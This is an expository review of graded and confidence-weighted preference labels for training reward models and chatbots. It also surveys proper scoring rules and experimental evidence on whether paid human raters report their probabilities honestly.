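On 448 held-out pairs, the method predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting cut-offs to an already trained reward model came within one level on at most 48.7% of pairs. Developers who want scores that reflect how strong a preference is therefore need to use the grades during training.

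### Paying for the better response

Whitfill and Slocum argue that binary labels leave out some information that more data cannot recover. Their proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers could agree on both judgements but want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their raters would produce identical datasets of wins and losses, so any training method would choose the same model for both developers, and one of them would get the wrong model.

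Whitfill and Slocum want to know how much each improvement matters, so their result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that finer labels stop mattering when data is unlimited. That finding is about estimating the share of people who prefer each response, which enough binary labels will reveal.

They solve this by training on willingness to pay with squared error. They prove that this finds the developer's preferred model if the data covers every prompt and response and the stated amounts are correct. To test it, they built CardinalPrefs, a dataset of more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, stated the most they would happily spend to get the better response. For some of the data, they instead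 valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

The payments were hypothetical, so the reports were not incentive compatible. A labeler lost nothing by writing $50 for an improvement they valued at $5. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments produced broadly similar answers. The labelers earned about $15 an hour plus a bonus for agreeing with one another, which rewarded them for predicting a colleague's answer rather than reporting their own valuation. On a small set of shared pairs, they agreed about 67% of the time. Each training pair had only one labeler, so the main dataset can't show whether two people would put similar prices on the same improvement.

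The amounts contain information that a model can learn. On held-out pairs, a model trained on them predicted willingness to pay with 55.92% less squared error than one trained with DPO on the binary choices. This comparison is biased toward the first model, because its training directly minimizes this error. Tests of the resulting language models are therefore more informative.

In the simplest test, labelers chose between two models that differed on three prompts, and the researchers checked whether training on the labelers' answers to the individual prompts would favour the same model. Training on willingness to pay did so in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, willingness to pay matched the labelers' choice 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. This is the most direct evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs, but the researchers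 had piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after it looked promising.

In a second test, a reward model supplied the exact strength of each preference. Training on these strengths produced 50% more reward than DPO and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The simulated labels had none of the noise of human reports, so the result shows how much preference strength helps when raters report it perfectly.

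The third test used the human amounts to train a chatbot:

| Measure | DPO | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
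| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model got about as many pairs right overall, but it did better on the ones that mattered more and worse on style. A developer would want that trade from this data. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. It reports "almost 55%" more wins on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, which is a gain of 2.1 percentage points.

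The gain also varied with how strongly training held the model to its starting point. On the measure weighted by willingness to pay, the gain was 28.4 points at the weakest setting, 3.9 at the middle one and 5.4 at the strongest. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. On the MMLU exam questions, the model scored 56.4%, compared with 56.7% for DPO.

### Using only the order of preference strengths

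Dollar amounts assume that one rater's $5 is comparable to another's. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, need only the order of preference strengths within a group, such as all the pairs judged by one rater. They sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest and train the reward model to reproduce that order. For k pairs with score gaps d₁ to dₖ, the probability of the recorded order is the product, over every position j, of

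exp(dⱼ) / (exp(dⱼ) + … + exp(dₖ) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary pair with a reward gap of zero, placed at the bottom of the ranking. Ranking every real pair above it trains the model to score each preferred response higher than its rival. A group with one pair gives exp(d) / (exp(d) + 1), the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can mix pairs with and without a strength signal.

In simulations, where response times reflected the true strength of preference, the method matched Bradley-Terry training with only 61–83% as much data. The researchers then tried three signals on MultiPref, whose 227 crowdworkers had marked each preference as clear or slight. Ranking pairs by how well four raters agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the raters' clear or slight marks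 raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response time did not help, perhaps because the crowdworkers also had to write justifications and answer other questions.

The raters' self-reported signal added almost nothing, which is discouraging for graded labels. But a scale with only two grades makes it hard to rank pairs, and the researchers also suspect that the raters' statements were noisy. Agreement worked better, but it requires several labels for each pair, and it is more a measure of how many people share a preference than of how strongly any one person holds it.

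### Confidence from models instead of raters

AI judges can also state probabilities. Li and colleagues trained language models to predict the share of a population that would prefer response B. The model states a probability p and receives a reward based on a single label y, which is 1 if the labeler chose B and 0 otherwise. The Brier version of the reward is

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

The alternative is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice. Both are proper scoring rules, so the model scores highest on average by predicting the true share, even though each label is only yes or no.

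The Brier reward worked better, probably because the logarithmic one penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that training becomes unstable. With Gemma 2 as the judge, the Brier-trained version agreed with the majority on 87.1% of pairs, compared with 85.5% for the version trained on the logarithmic reward. Rescaling an untrained judge's probabilities with a single number is much simpler and did slightly better on one measure of calibration (an error of 0.083 compared with 0.088), but that judge agreed with the majority less often, at 80.7%.

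Li and colleagues also compared two ways of dividing 50,000 labels. Judges trained on 50,000 pairs with one binary label each did better than judges trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. They conclude that variety matters more than precise labels. But they trained the first group with reinforcement learning and the second to imitate the averaged answer, so the number of pairs may not explain the whole difference.

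Google's Gemini supplied the training labels, so the researchers also tested the judges on about 1,000 pairs with three human labels each. The Brier-trained Gemma judge matched the human majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Their scores were nearly equal on F1, a measure that balances missed and false verdicts, with 0.622 for the Gemma judge and 0.618 for GPT-4.

Confidence can also determine how much a label counts. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model on a fraction of the human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. They then weighted each new label by

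weight = 2 × (σ(d) − 0.5)

where d is the small model's score gap. A pair to which it assigns a 60% chance gets a weight of 0.2, and a pair at 95% gets 0.9. Weighting worked better than keeping only the most confident 30% of labels, with average scores of 72.3% and 68.5%. In one experiment, a larger model trained this way, with human labels for only 20% of the data, scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for one trained on all the human labels.

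These scores come from single runs. They measure how often another reward model rates the trained model's answer above the one it gave before preference training. The small labelers agreed with the human labels only 63–69% of the time, so their success may partly reflect the two reward models scoring answers similarly. The advantage over human labels also tended to shrink as the trained model grew. On Anthropic's data, it was 9.9 points for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.8 points for one with 14 billion. For the larger model, giving every machine label equal weight did slightly better than weighting labels by confidence.

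## How can payment make an honest probability the best report?

Soft labels, margins and weights all use the rater's number as reported. If a rater writes 95% only because high figures pay better, the reward model still trains on 95%. Payment can remove the incentive to exaggerate when somebody can check the answer afterwards, as with the year the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a rater is 70% sure that response A gives the right year. The developer asks her for a probability, looks up the year, and pays her according to both. The payment formula needs to make writing 70% earn her the most on average.

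Such a formula is called a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting, where Brier looked in 1950 for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. A rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster believes, no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The distinction matters for pay because a flat fee, which is the same for every report, is proper but not strictly proper.

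### One dollar minus the squared error

Brier's quadratic rule, which Li and colleagues used to train AI judges, is the simplest strictly proper one. Let p be the rater's belief that A is correct and q the probability she reports. She receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if A is correct and 1 − q² if it isn't. Her average payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on what she believes, so her report can't change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report earns more than any other. Multiplying all the payments by the same positive number, or adding a fixed sum to each, doesn't change which report is best, so the developer can scale the rule to any budget.

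A more obvious bonus would pay her in proportion to the probability she placed on the truth, so that a report of 80% earns 80 cents if A is correct and 20 cents if B is. The table compares the two formulas for the rater who is 70% sure:

| Report | Quadratic, A correct | Quadratic, B correct | Quadratic, average | Proportional, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75¢ | 75¢ | 75¢ | 50¢ |
| 60% | 84¢ | 64¢ | 78¢ | 54¢ |
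| 70% | 91¢ | 51¢ | 79¢ | 58¢ |
| 80% | 96¢ | 36¢ | 78¢ | 62¢ |
| 100% | 100¢ | 0¢ | 70¢ | 70¢ |

Under the proportional formula, an honest report earns 58 cents on average, while claiming certainty earns 70. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this formula as its example of a natural but poor choice. Anyone who thinks A is even slightly more likely than B does best by reporting 100%, so a rater at 51% and a rater at 99% would submit the same number. A vendor that simply paid more for confident correct answers would encourage raters to overstate their confidence.

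The quadratic column also has a weakness, because expected pay barely changes near the honest report. Properness guarantees that honesty pays best, but not by how much. Being ten points off costs a rater one cent on average if the largest possible bonus is a dollar, and a tenth of a cent if it is 10 cents. A rater who types 50% every time to avoid thinking gives up 4 cents out of an expected 79 on this question.

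Changing the payment formula can't do much about this. Healy's lecture slides on experimental economics, *ExpEcon Methods*, give a theorem about rules whose payments stay between zero and a fixed maximum. Such a rule can penalize errors more than the quadratic rule around some beliefs only by penalizing them less around others, so no other rule has a stronger minimum incentive. A developer who wants ten-point errors to cost raters more, whatever they believe, has to put more money at stake.

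The same formula gives the value of checking. An honest rater earns 1 − p(1 − p) dollars on average and would earn a full dollar if she looked up the year, so checking gains her p(1 − p). That is 25 cents for a guesser at 50%, 21 cents for the rater at 70%, and about 5 cents for one who is already 95% sure. If the maximum payment is 10 cents, even the guesser gains only 2.5 cents, which may not be worth the time.

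### Confidence levels as a menu of bets

Healy uses an illustration that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage to explain why proper rules work. A rater chooses among three options: $100 if A is correct, $100 if B is correct, or a guaranteed $75. If she cares only about the average payment, she bets on A when her confidence in A is above 75%, bets on B when it is below 25%, and otherwise takes the $75. Her choice reveals which of these three ranges her confidence falls in without her having to state a probability.

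Adding more bets to the menu makes the ranges narrower. A probability report is the limiting case, in which each number from 0 to 100% is a bet with its own pair of payments, and the honest number is the bet she likes best. Savage proved in 1971 that every proper rule has this structure. An honest rater's average payment, plotted against her belief, is a curve that bends upwards, and the average payment for each possible report is a straight line touching that curve at one point. Any curve that bends upwards gives a proper rule, so there are infinitely many proper rules, and a developer can replace a slider with a few confidence buttons and still have one.

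### The logarithmic rule

The best-known alternative pays the rater the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the true answer. If she believes an answer is true with probability p and reports q, her average payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so suppose the developer adds a dollar. A report of 70% then earns the rater 64 cents if A is correct and costs her 20 cents if it isn't. If she is wrong, she owes $3.61 after reporting 99%, $5.91 after reporting 99.9%, and an unlimited amount after reporting 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the rule when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters, because it gives people a strong reason to think before ruling anything out.

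Crowdsourcing sites generally let clients pay workers but not fine them, so a developer using the logarithmic rule would have to limit reports to a range such as 1% to 99%. If payments are then rescaled to fit between zero and a dollar, a rater who believes 99% but reports 89% loses 1.8 cents on average, compared with 1 cent under the quadratic rule. A rater who believes 70% but reports 60% loses only half a cent. The logarithmic rule therefore suits a check for dangerous medical errors better than a check for which of two adequate answers is right.

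### Raters who dislike risk

All these calculations assume that the rater cares only about her average payment. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who is 70% confident and reports 70% receives either 91 cents or 51 cents, depending on the answer. If she reports 50% instead, she receives 75 cents either way. Many people would give up 4 cents on average for that certainty, or would report something between 50% and 70% to reduce the risk.

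The size of the effect depends on how strongly she dislikes risk. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, she does best by reporting about 65% when she believes 70%, and just under 90% when she believes 95%. These reports are too close to 50%, so a developer who compares her with a colleague who dislikes risk less will mistake their different attitudes to risk for a difference in knowledge.

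One remedy is to keep the payments small, since hardly anyone worries about losing a few cents. But small payments also shrink the already tiny amount a rater loses by reporting carelessly. Another remedy is to measure each rater's attitude to risk and correct her reports afterwards, which requires extra questions and a model of her preferences.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, solve the problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. For a probability report, the procedure is:

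1. The rater reports q.
2. The developer looks up the answer and calculates the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if A is correct and q² if it isn't.
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1.
4. The rater wins the prize if her error is below the number.

An error of 0.09 gives her a 91% chance of winning, because 91% of the possible draws are above 0.09. Each cent in the quadratic table becomes a percentage point of the chance of winning, so a rater who is 70% confident and reports 70% has a 79% chance of the prize overall.

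The proof is short. She can end up with only two results, the prize or nothing. Write u(prize) and u(0) for how much she values each, and w for her overall chance of winning. Her expected satisfaction is

u(0) + w × [u(prize) − u(0)]

If she prefers the prize to nothing, this is highest when w is highest, whatever her attitude to risk. Since w equals one minus her expected squared error, the proof for the quadratic rule applies and her best report is p.

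Hossain and Okui note that the method fails if the rater has another stake in the answer. Suppose a vendor drops raters who pick the wrong response on a gold question. A rater who is wrong would lose the work, so she might value the prize more in that case and report less confidence than she has, as insurance. No scoring rule can correct for such a stake unless its designer knows her preferences completely. The method also requires her beliefs to behave like probabilities, which they may not do if she has only a vague hunch.

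The rater must also be willing to combine two kinds of uncertainty, her own doubt about the date and the computer's draw, into a single chance of winning. Healy describes a version that avoids this. The rater imagines a list of 100 rows, each offering a choice between "$8 if A is correct" and "$8 with a chance of r%", where r runs from 1 to 100. Her reported probability is the row at which she switches from the bet to the lottery, and the computer picks one row to count. If she overstates 70% as 90% and the computer picks row 80, she keeps a bet she thinks has a 70% chance of paying when she could have had an 80% chance. The reasoning is easier to follow, but the incentive is half as strong. A ten-point misreport lowers her chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule. Laboratory tests have had mixed results on whether people respond to these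 rules as the proofs predict.

### Double or nothing

Many raters will never want to report exact probabilities, and a developer may only need them to stop guessing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) observe that crowdsourcing workers usually earn in proportion to how much they complete, so they answer questions they know nothing about. Shah and Zhou add an "I'm not sure" button and a bonus that gives workers a reason to press it.

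The developer chooses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which an answer is welcome, and hides some gold questions in the task. Each rater has a starting bonus, and each gold question multiplies it by

- 1/T if she answers correctly
- 1 if she skips
- 0 if she answers wrongly.

With a threshold of 0.5, the bonus doubles for every correct answer and drops to zero after any wrong one, which explains the title. That threshold is useless for a choice between two responses, because even a guesser has a 50% chance of being right. A threshold of 0.75 is more sensible and makes the multiplier 4/3.

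Suppose there are three gold questions and the maximum bonus is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 33.75 cents and rises by a third with each correct answer, to 45, 60 and then 80 cents. If a rater is 70% sure of an answer, giving it multiplies her expected bonus by 0.7 × 4/3 ≈ 0.93, while skipping leaves it unchanged, so she should skip. If she is 80% sure, the multiplier is about 1.07, so she should answer. At 75%, the two options have the same expected bonus. She doesn't know which questions are gold, so she has to treat every question this way.

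A gentler rule also sets the threshold at 0.75. It divides the 80 cents equally between the gold questions, then pays the full share for a correct answer, three quarters of it for a skip, and nothing for an error. What each rule pays differs most for the raters whom the developer least wants to reward:

| Behaviour on three gold questions | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80¢ | 80¢ |
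| Two correct, one skipped | 60¢ | 73¢ |
| Two correct, one wrong | 0¢ | 53¢ |
| Skips everything | 34¢ | 60¢ |
| Clicks at random, on average | 10¢ | 40¢ |

Shah and Zhou prove that the multiplying rule is the only incentive-compatible rule that satisfies "no free lunch", the condition that a rater whose attempted gold answers are all wrong receives the minimum payment. It follows in a few steps from these two requirements that a single mistake must wipe out the bonus, although "no free lunch" on its own is much milder than that.

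A rater whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping. Whatever she does on the other questions,

T × (pay if correct) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose a rater answers one gold question wrongly and skips the rest. The condition sets her bonus to zero. If she then answers one of the questions she skipped, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, and payments can't be negative, so she must receive nothing whether this answer is correct or wrong. Repeating the argument for each remaining question shows that one wrong answer makes the bonus zero, however many other answers are correct. Since a wrong answer pays zero, the equation also implies that a correct answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip, which is the multiplying rule.

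A rater who skips every question still collects 34 cents for no work. Using more gold questions reduces this amount, to 8 cents with eight of them. But no incentive-compatible rule can cut it to the minimum payment, because a rater who was unsure of every answer would then do better to guess than to skip.

The rule extends to a few confidence levels. In one of Shah and Zhou's experiments, workers looked at photographs of bridges and decided whether each showed the Golden Gate Bridge. An answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% if correct and reduced it to zero if wrong. An answer marked "moderately sure" raised it by 40% if correct and halved it if wrong, and "I don't know" left it unchanged. Under this rule, workers do best to choose "I don't know" below 56% confidence, "moderately sure" from 56% to 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that. Multiplying is again the only possible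 form of the rule under a weaker version of no free lunch, which applies when the rater marks all her attempted answers with the highest confidence and all are wrong.

The experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and covered nine tasks, including naming dog breeds and transcribing audio. In each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form with a fixed bonus per correct gold answer, 35 could skip questions, and 35 gave confidence levels. Workers who could skip or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was usually the same or lower. Skipping hard questions would lower that error rate by itself, so the majority vote across several workers is a more useful comparison. On the five multiple-choice tasks, the vote was usually more accurate with the skip option, and in many cases it had at most half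 as many errors.

These results don't isolate the effect of the payment rule, because no group had a skip button with ordinary pay. Perhaps many workers would have skipped when unsure just because the form allowed it. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that moderate changes to the payment amounts would have changed the results much, since workers had only brief exposure to the rule. They expect incentive compatibility to matter more over months, once workers have had time to look for ways to game the pay.

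Risk aversion is also a bigger problem here than under the quadratic rule, because one mistake costs the whole bonus. A rater whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her bonus would skip a question unless she was at least 87% sure of her answer, although the developer set the threshold at 75%. Shah and Zhou can adjust the payments to prevent this if they know how she values money. They also argue that workers do tens or hundreds of such tasks a day, so good and bad luck average out. That argument is weaker for long chatbot comparisons, because a rater may complete only a few dozen in a day. An error in the gold answers would also wipe out the bonus of raters who got the question right.

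Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, use a related approach for multiple-choice questions, in which workers tick every option that might be correct. If one worker hesitates between "cheetah" and "leopard" and another between "cheetah" and "jaguar", their ticks together point to the cheetah, whereas single choices might have produced one vote for the leopard and one for the jaguar. The bonus falls by a fixed percentage for each extra tick and drops to zero if the correct option is not ticked.

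No payment rule can make people tick every option they consider possible, however unlikely, so the proof assumes that they never give an option a probability between zero and some small value. With a 10% reduction per tick, for example, it isn't worth keeping an option with a 5% chance. When there are only two options, ticking both is the same as skipping, and a 25% reduction gives the same 0.75 threshold as before.

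### Prizes, rankings and cut-offs

A proper scoring rule works because the rater's income rises in step with her score. If the developer uses the same scores to award a prize or decide who keeps working, the rater wants to maximize her chance of finishing above a cutoff rather than her average score.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which two people forecast one event and the better score wins the only prize. One believes the event has an 80% chance, and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. By her own estimate, exaggerating makes her four times as likely to win, even though the quadratic score is still proper. Sempere (2020)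 points out in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that finishing in the top few is a different goal from being accurate, so giving prizes to several top forecasters has the same flaw.

People do act on this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. In an interview afterwards, Landgraf described modelling both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

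*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasters can still gain by misreporting when a contest covers many questions, though organizers often assume the problem fades. In one example, a single forecaster knows the true odds of every event, which we can suppose are always 90%, and the others know nothing and always report 50%. If the informed forecaster reports 90%, she beats the others when more than 70% of her predicted outcomes occur, but if she reports 70%, she needs only more than 60%. The lower report reduces her average score but makes her more likely to win. Forecasters who are behind have a motive to exaggerate instead, since a bold report gives them at least some chance of catching up.

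The gain from hedging in this example is small when there are many events, because the informed forecaster would almost certainly win anyway. But her reports, which are what the organizer wanted, are still wrong by 20 points. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters stay close to honesty when they are closely matched and uncertain about each other's reports, because each one's chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with their score.

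Cut-offs for continued work create the same two temptations, even if raters never compete. Suppose a rater is 70% sure of her answer to her last gold question and must reach a minimum score on it to keep her job. Under the quadratic rule, an honest report scores 91 if she is right and 51 if she is wrong.

| Score needed | Chance of staying if she reports 50% | 70% (honest) | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
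| 74 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 95 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

If she needs 74, she should report 50%, which guarantees her 75. If she needs 95, an honest report is sure to fall short, so she should claim to be certain. A small bonus for accuracy is unlikely to outweigh the risk of losing weeks of work, so the cut-off can determine what she reports even when the pay formula is proper.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that chooses its winner without randomness can always make honesty the strictly best report. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result. They instead use a lottery in which everyone starts with an equal chance of the prize, and each person's chance rises or falls in proportion to the gap between their score and the average score of the others.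 Honesty is then the best report because it gives a forecaster the highest expected score, and so the best chance of winning.

The lottery often picks the wrong person. In the case with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the better forecaster has only a 51.5% chance of winning if the event happens. When the events are unrelated, Witkowski and colleagues run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most, which almost always selects the best forecaster once there are enough events. A vendor could decide who gets more work in a similar way, though it would lose some good raters by chance. An easier precaution, based on Monroe and colleagues' advice to limit what a leaderboard reveals, is to hide running scores from raters. A rater who doesn't know her score can't tell whether to hedge or exaggerate.

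## Do people report honestly when a scoring rule pays them?

A proof that honesty pays best is useful to a developer only if raters behave as the proof assumes. Economists test this by telling people the true probability of an event, asking them to report it, and paying them according to a scoring rule. An honest report repeats that probability, so the experimenter can easily spot a false one.

The first tests of the binarized rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, were encouraging. Hossain and Okui told 153 students in Japan how many balls of each colour an urn contained and asked them for the chance of drawing a particular colour. In a 2010 version of their paper, the typical error was about 10 percentage points under the binarized rule and 13 under the plain quadratic rule. Reports under the binarized rule still leaned slightly towards the middle. When the true chance was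 80%, the average report was about 76%.

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, note that Hossain and Okui dropped some inaccurate reports, including the worst 5%. They kept every report in their own test with 120 students in Melbourne, and the binarized rule still did better. When the true chance wasn't 50%, students who disliked risk missed it by an average of 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule. Other students did about equally well under both. Both studies compared only paid rules, so they can't show whether either rule works better than simply asking.

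### More information, less honesty

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked whether people report more honestly when they know how the binarized rule pays. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10, and reported that chance on a slider. The instructions told every student that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

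The groups differed in what else they learned about the payoffs. In the full-information group, the screen showed the chance of winning at any slider position. For example, reporting 80% gave a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Another group also had a calculator that combined these two figures into one overall chance. A third group read a short description of the procedure without any figures, and a fourth was told only that accuracy was best. Each group had about 60 students.

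A false report is any number other than the chance on the screen. The last three columns cover only rounds in which the true chance wasn't 50%:

| Payoff information | False reports, all rounds | False reports | Moved towards 50% | Moved towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full figures | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full figures and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
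| Statement only | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Students were therefore most honest when they knew least about the payoffs. Most of the extra false reports in the full-information group were too close to 50%, and the average false report in that group was 16.7 points from the truth. In an earlier working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) found an error rate above 40% with full information. Only 15% of participants in that group consistently told the truth, compared with half of the statement-only group.

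Another group started with only the statement, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. This makes it unlikely that the full-information group was just less careful to begin with.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the middle. It had no new participants, so it can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Danz and colleagues tested the quadratic rule online with new participants, 60 in each group. False reports were again more common with payoff figures (39.2%) than without them (25.6%).

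### Choosing among the bare payoffs

Danz and colleagues call a rule *behaviorally* incentive compatible if it encourages honesty in practice as well as in theory. They propose two minimum conditions. First, telling people about the incentives should make their reports more honest. Second, most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the one that is best under the theory. The binarized rule failed the first condition in the slider experiment.

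To test the second, the researchers removed any mention of beliefs. They offered 162 participants a choice of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue. One pair gave a 100% chance of the prize on the red ticket and 0% on the blue. Another gave 99% and 19%, and so on through the payoffs the slider had offered. Participants knew the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of being the one that counted.

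When the red ticket had a 20% chance, 50.6% of participants chose a pair that was more evenly balanced than the best one and 19.8% chose a more lopsided one, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the chance was 30%, 38.3% chose a more balanced pair and 18.5% chose a more lopsided one, so at most 43% chose the best pair.

This test is strict, because choosing the pair next to the best one counts as a failure even though it lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point, or 8 cents on average. Many participants may not have cared about so little money. But indifference alone would not explain why about twice as many moved towards the middle as towards the nearer extreme, even at 30%.

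### Misunderstanding, hedging or habit

Some participants may have struggled to combine the two chances. The calculator did this for them, and when the true chance wasn't 50%, false reports fell from 52.8% to 39.8%. Danz and colleagues use the gaps between groups to attribute roughly 38% of the full-information group's false reports to the task itself, 25% to trouble combining the chances, and 37% to something else about the incentives. The 25% may be too low, because the calculator mainly helped participants who did well on a test of careful reasoning. Others may have misunderstood the payoffs even with the calculator.

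Hedging plausibly explains much of the rest. Suppose a participant knows there is a 99% chance that the urn is red. If she reports 89% instead, her chance of winning the prize if the urn is blue rises from 2% to 21%, while her chance if it is red falls only from 99.99% to 98.79%. The gain looks much larger than the loss, but blue is so unlikely that the honest report still gives her a slightly better chance overall. One participant mostly stayed close to 50%, explaining that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer chose.

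That participant described this as risk aversion, but the binarized rule is designed to remove the effect of risk aversion, and participants' measured risk attitudes did not predict who reported falsely. Hedgers seem to want similar odds of winning under both outcomes, even when this lowers their overall chance.

People might also have a general habit of answering near the middle. *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 379 participants bid in an auction against a computer that was equally likely to make any bid in a given range. They then divided 100 percentage points among five equal parts of the range to show how likely the computer's bid was to fall in each. The correct answer was 20% for each part, but more than 72% of participants answered differently. In the basic version, the average answers were 12%, 22%,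 30%, 24% and 12%.

The participants had passed a comprehension test, and their instructions advised honesty without giving the payment formula. Crosetto and colleagues argue that neither misunderstanding nor hedging explains the result. Participants' reports were also related to their bids, so some may have believed that middle bids were more likely. The experiment shows that simply telling people to be honest does not guarantee accurate reports.

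But "the middle" means different things in the two studies. Crosetto and colleagues' participants gave the middle outcomes too much probability, which made them seem too certain about the bid, while Danz and colleagues' participants moved their probabilities towards 50%, which made them seem less certain. A general habit of favouring the middle also can't explain why the second bias disappeared when the payoff figures were removed.

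The wording of a question can itself shift people's answers. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) asked people how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. Those who gave the chance of ranking first or not first put first place at 38% on average, while those who divided 100% among all four ranks put it at 22%. The incentives were the same, and Zihlmann had followed the advice to leave out the payoff figures.

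Zihlmann's model treats each report as a mixture of the person's belief and a default that splits the probability equally among the options:

report = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

The default is 50% with two options and 25% with four. That 25-point difference moved the average report by 16 points, so α, the weight on the default, is about 0.64. Solving for the belief gives about 17% in both groups. The two-option question makes people look overconfident, but on this account their belief is below the 25% average chance of ranking first.

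If the same thing happens with AI responses, a developer who adds "equally good" to a question about A and B could lower raters' stated confidence in A without changing their opinion. But the model can't be the whole explanation, because most participants in Crosetto and colleagues' experiment moved away from the equal split even though it was both the default and the correct answer.

### Paid rules against plain questions

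If a scoring rule can distort reports, a developer might do better to ask for a probability without paying extra for it. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared an unpaid question with the binarized rule and with the version in which people switch from a bet to a lottery. Participants found both paid methods harder and took longer to answer. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than the unpaid question, and the switching method also reduced accuracy, but by less.

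According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper, people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the switching method but not under the binarized rule. This counts against the idea that only people who struggle with numbers have trouble with the binarized rule.

An earlier study, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021), had results more favorable to the paid rules. It used 470 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group received a flat 20 cents for each part of the study, while the others could win 40 cents under one of the two paid rules. When the true probability could be worked out, all three groups were about equally accurate on average, but less educated workers were more accurate with the paid rules than with the flat payment.

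The same workers also gave their confidence that statements about politics and history were true, and estimated how likely other people were to judge the statements correctly. On these questions, answers of exactly 50% were most common with the flat fee and least common with the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon suggest that the incentive made people think long enough to form an opinion. The binarized rule can therefore push people towards 50% when they already know the probability, and away from it when they would otherwise not think about the question.

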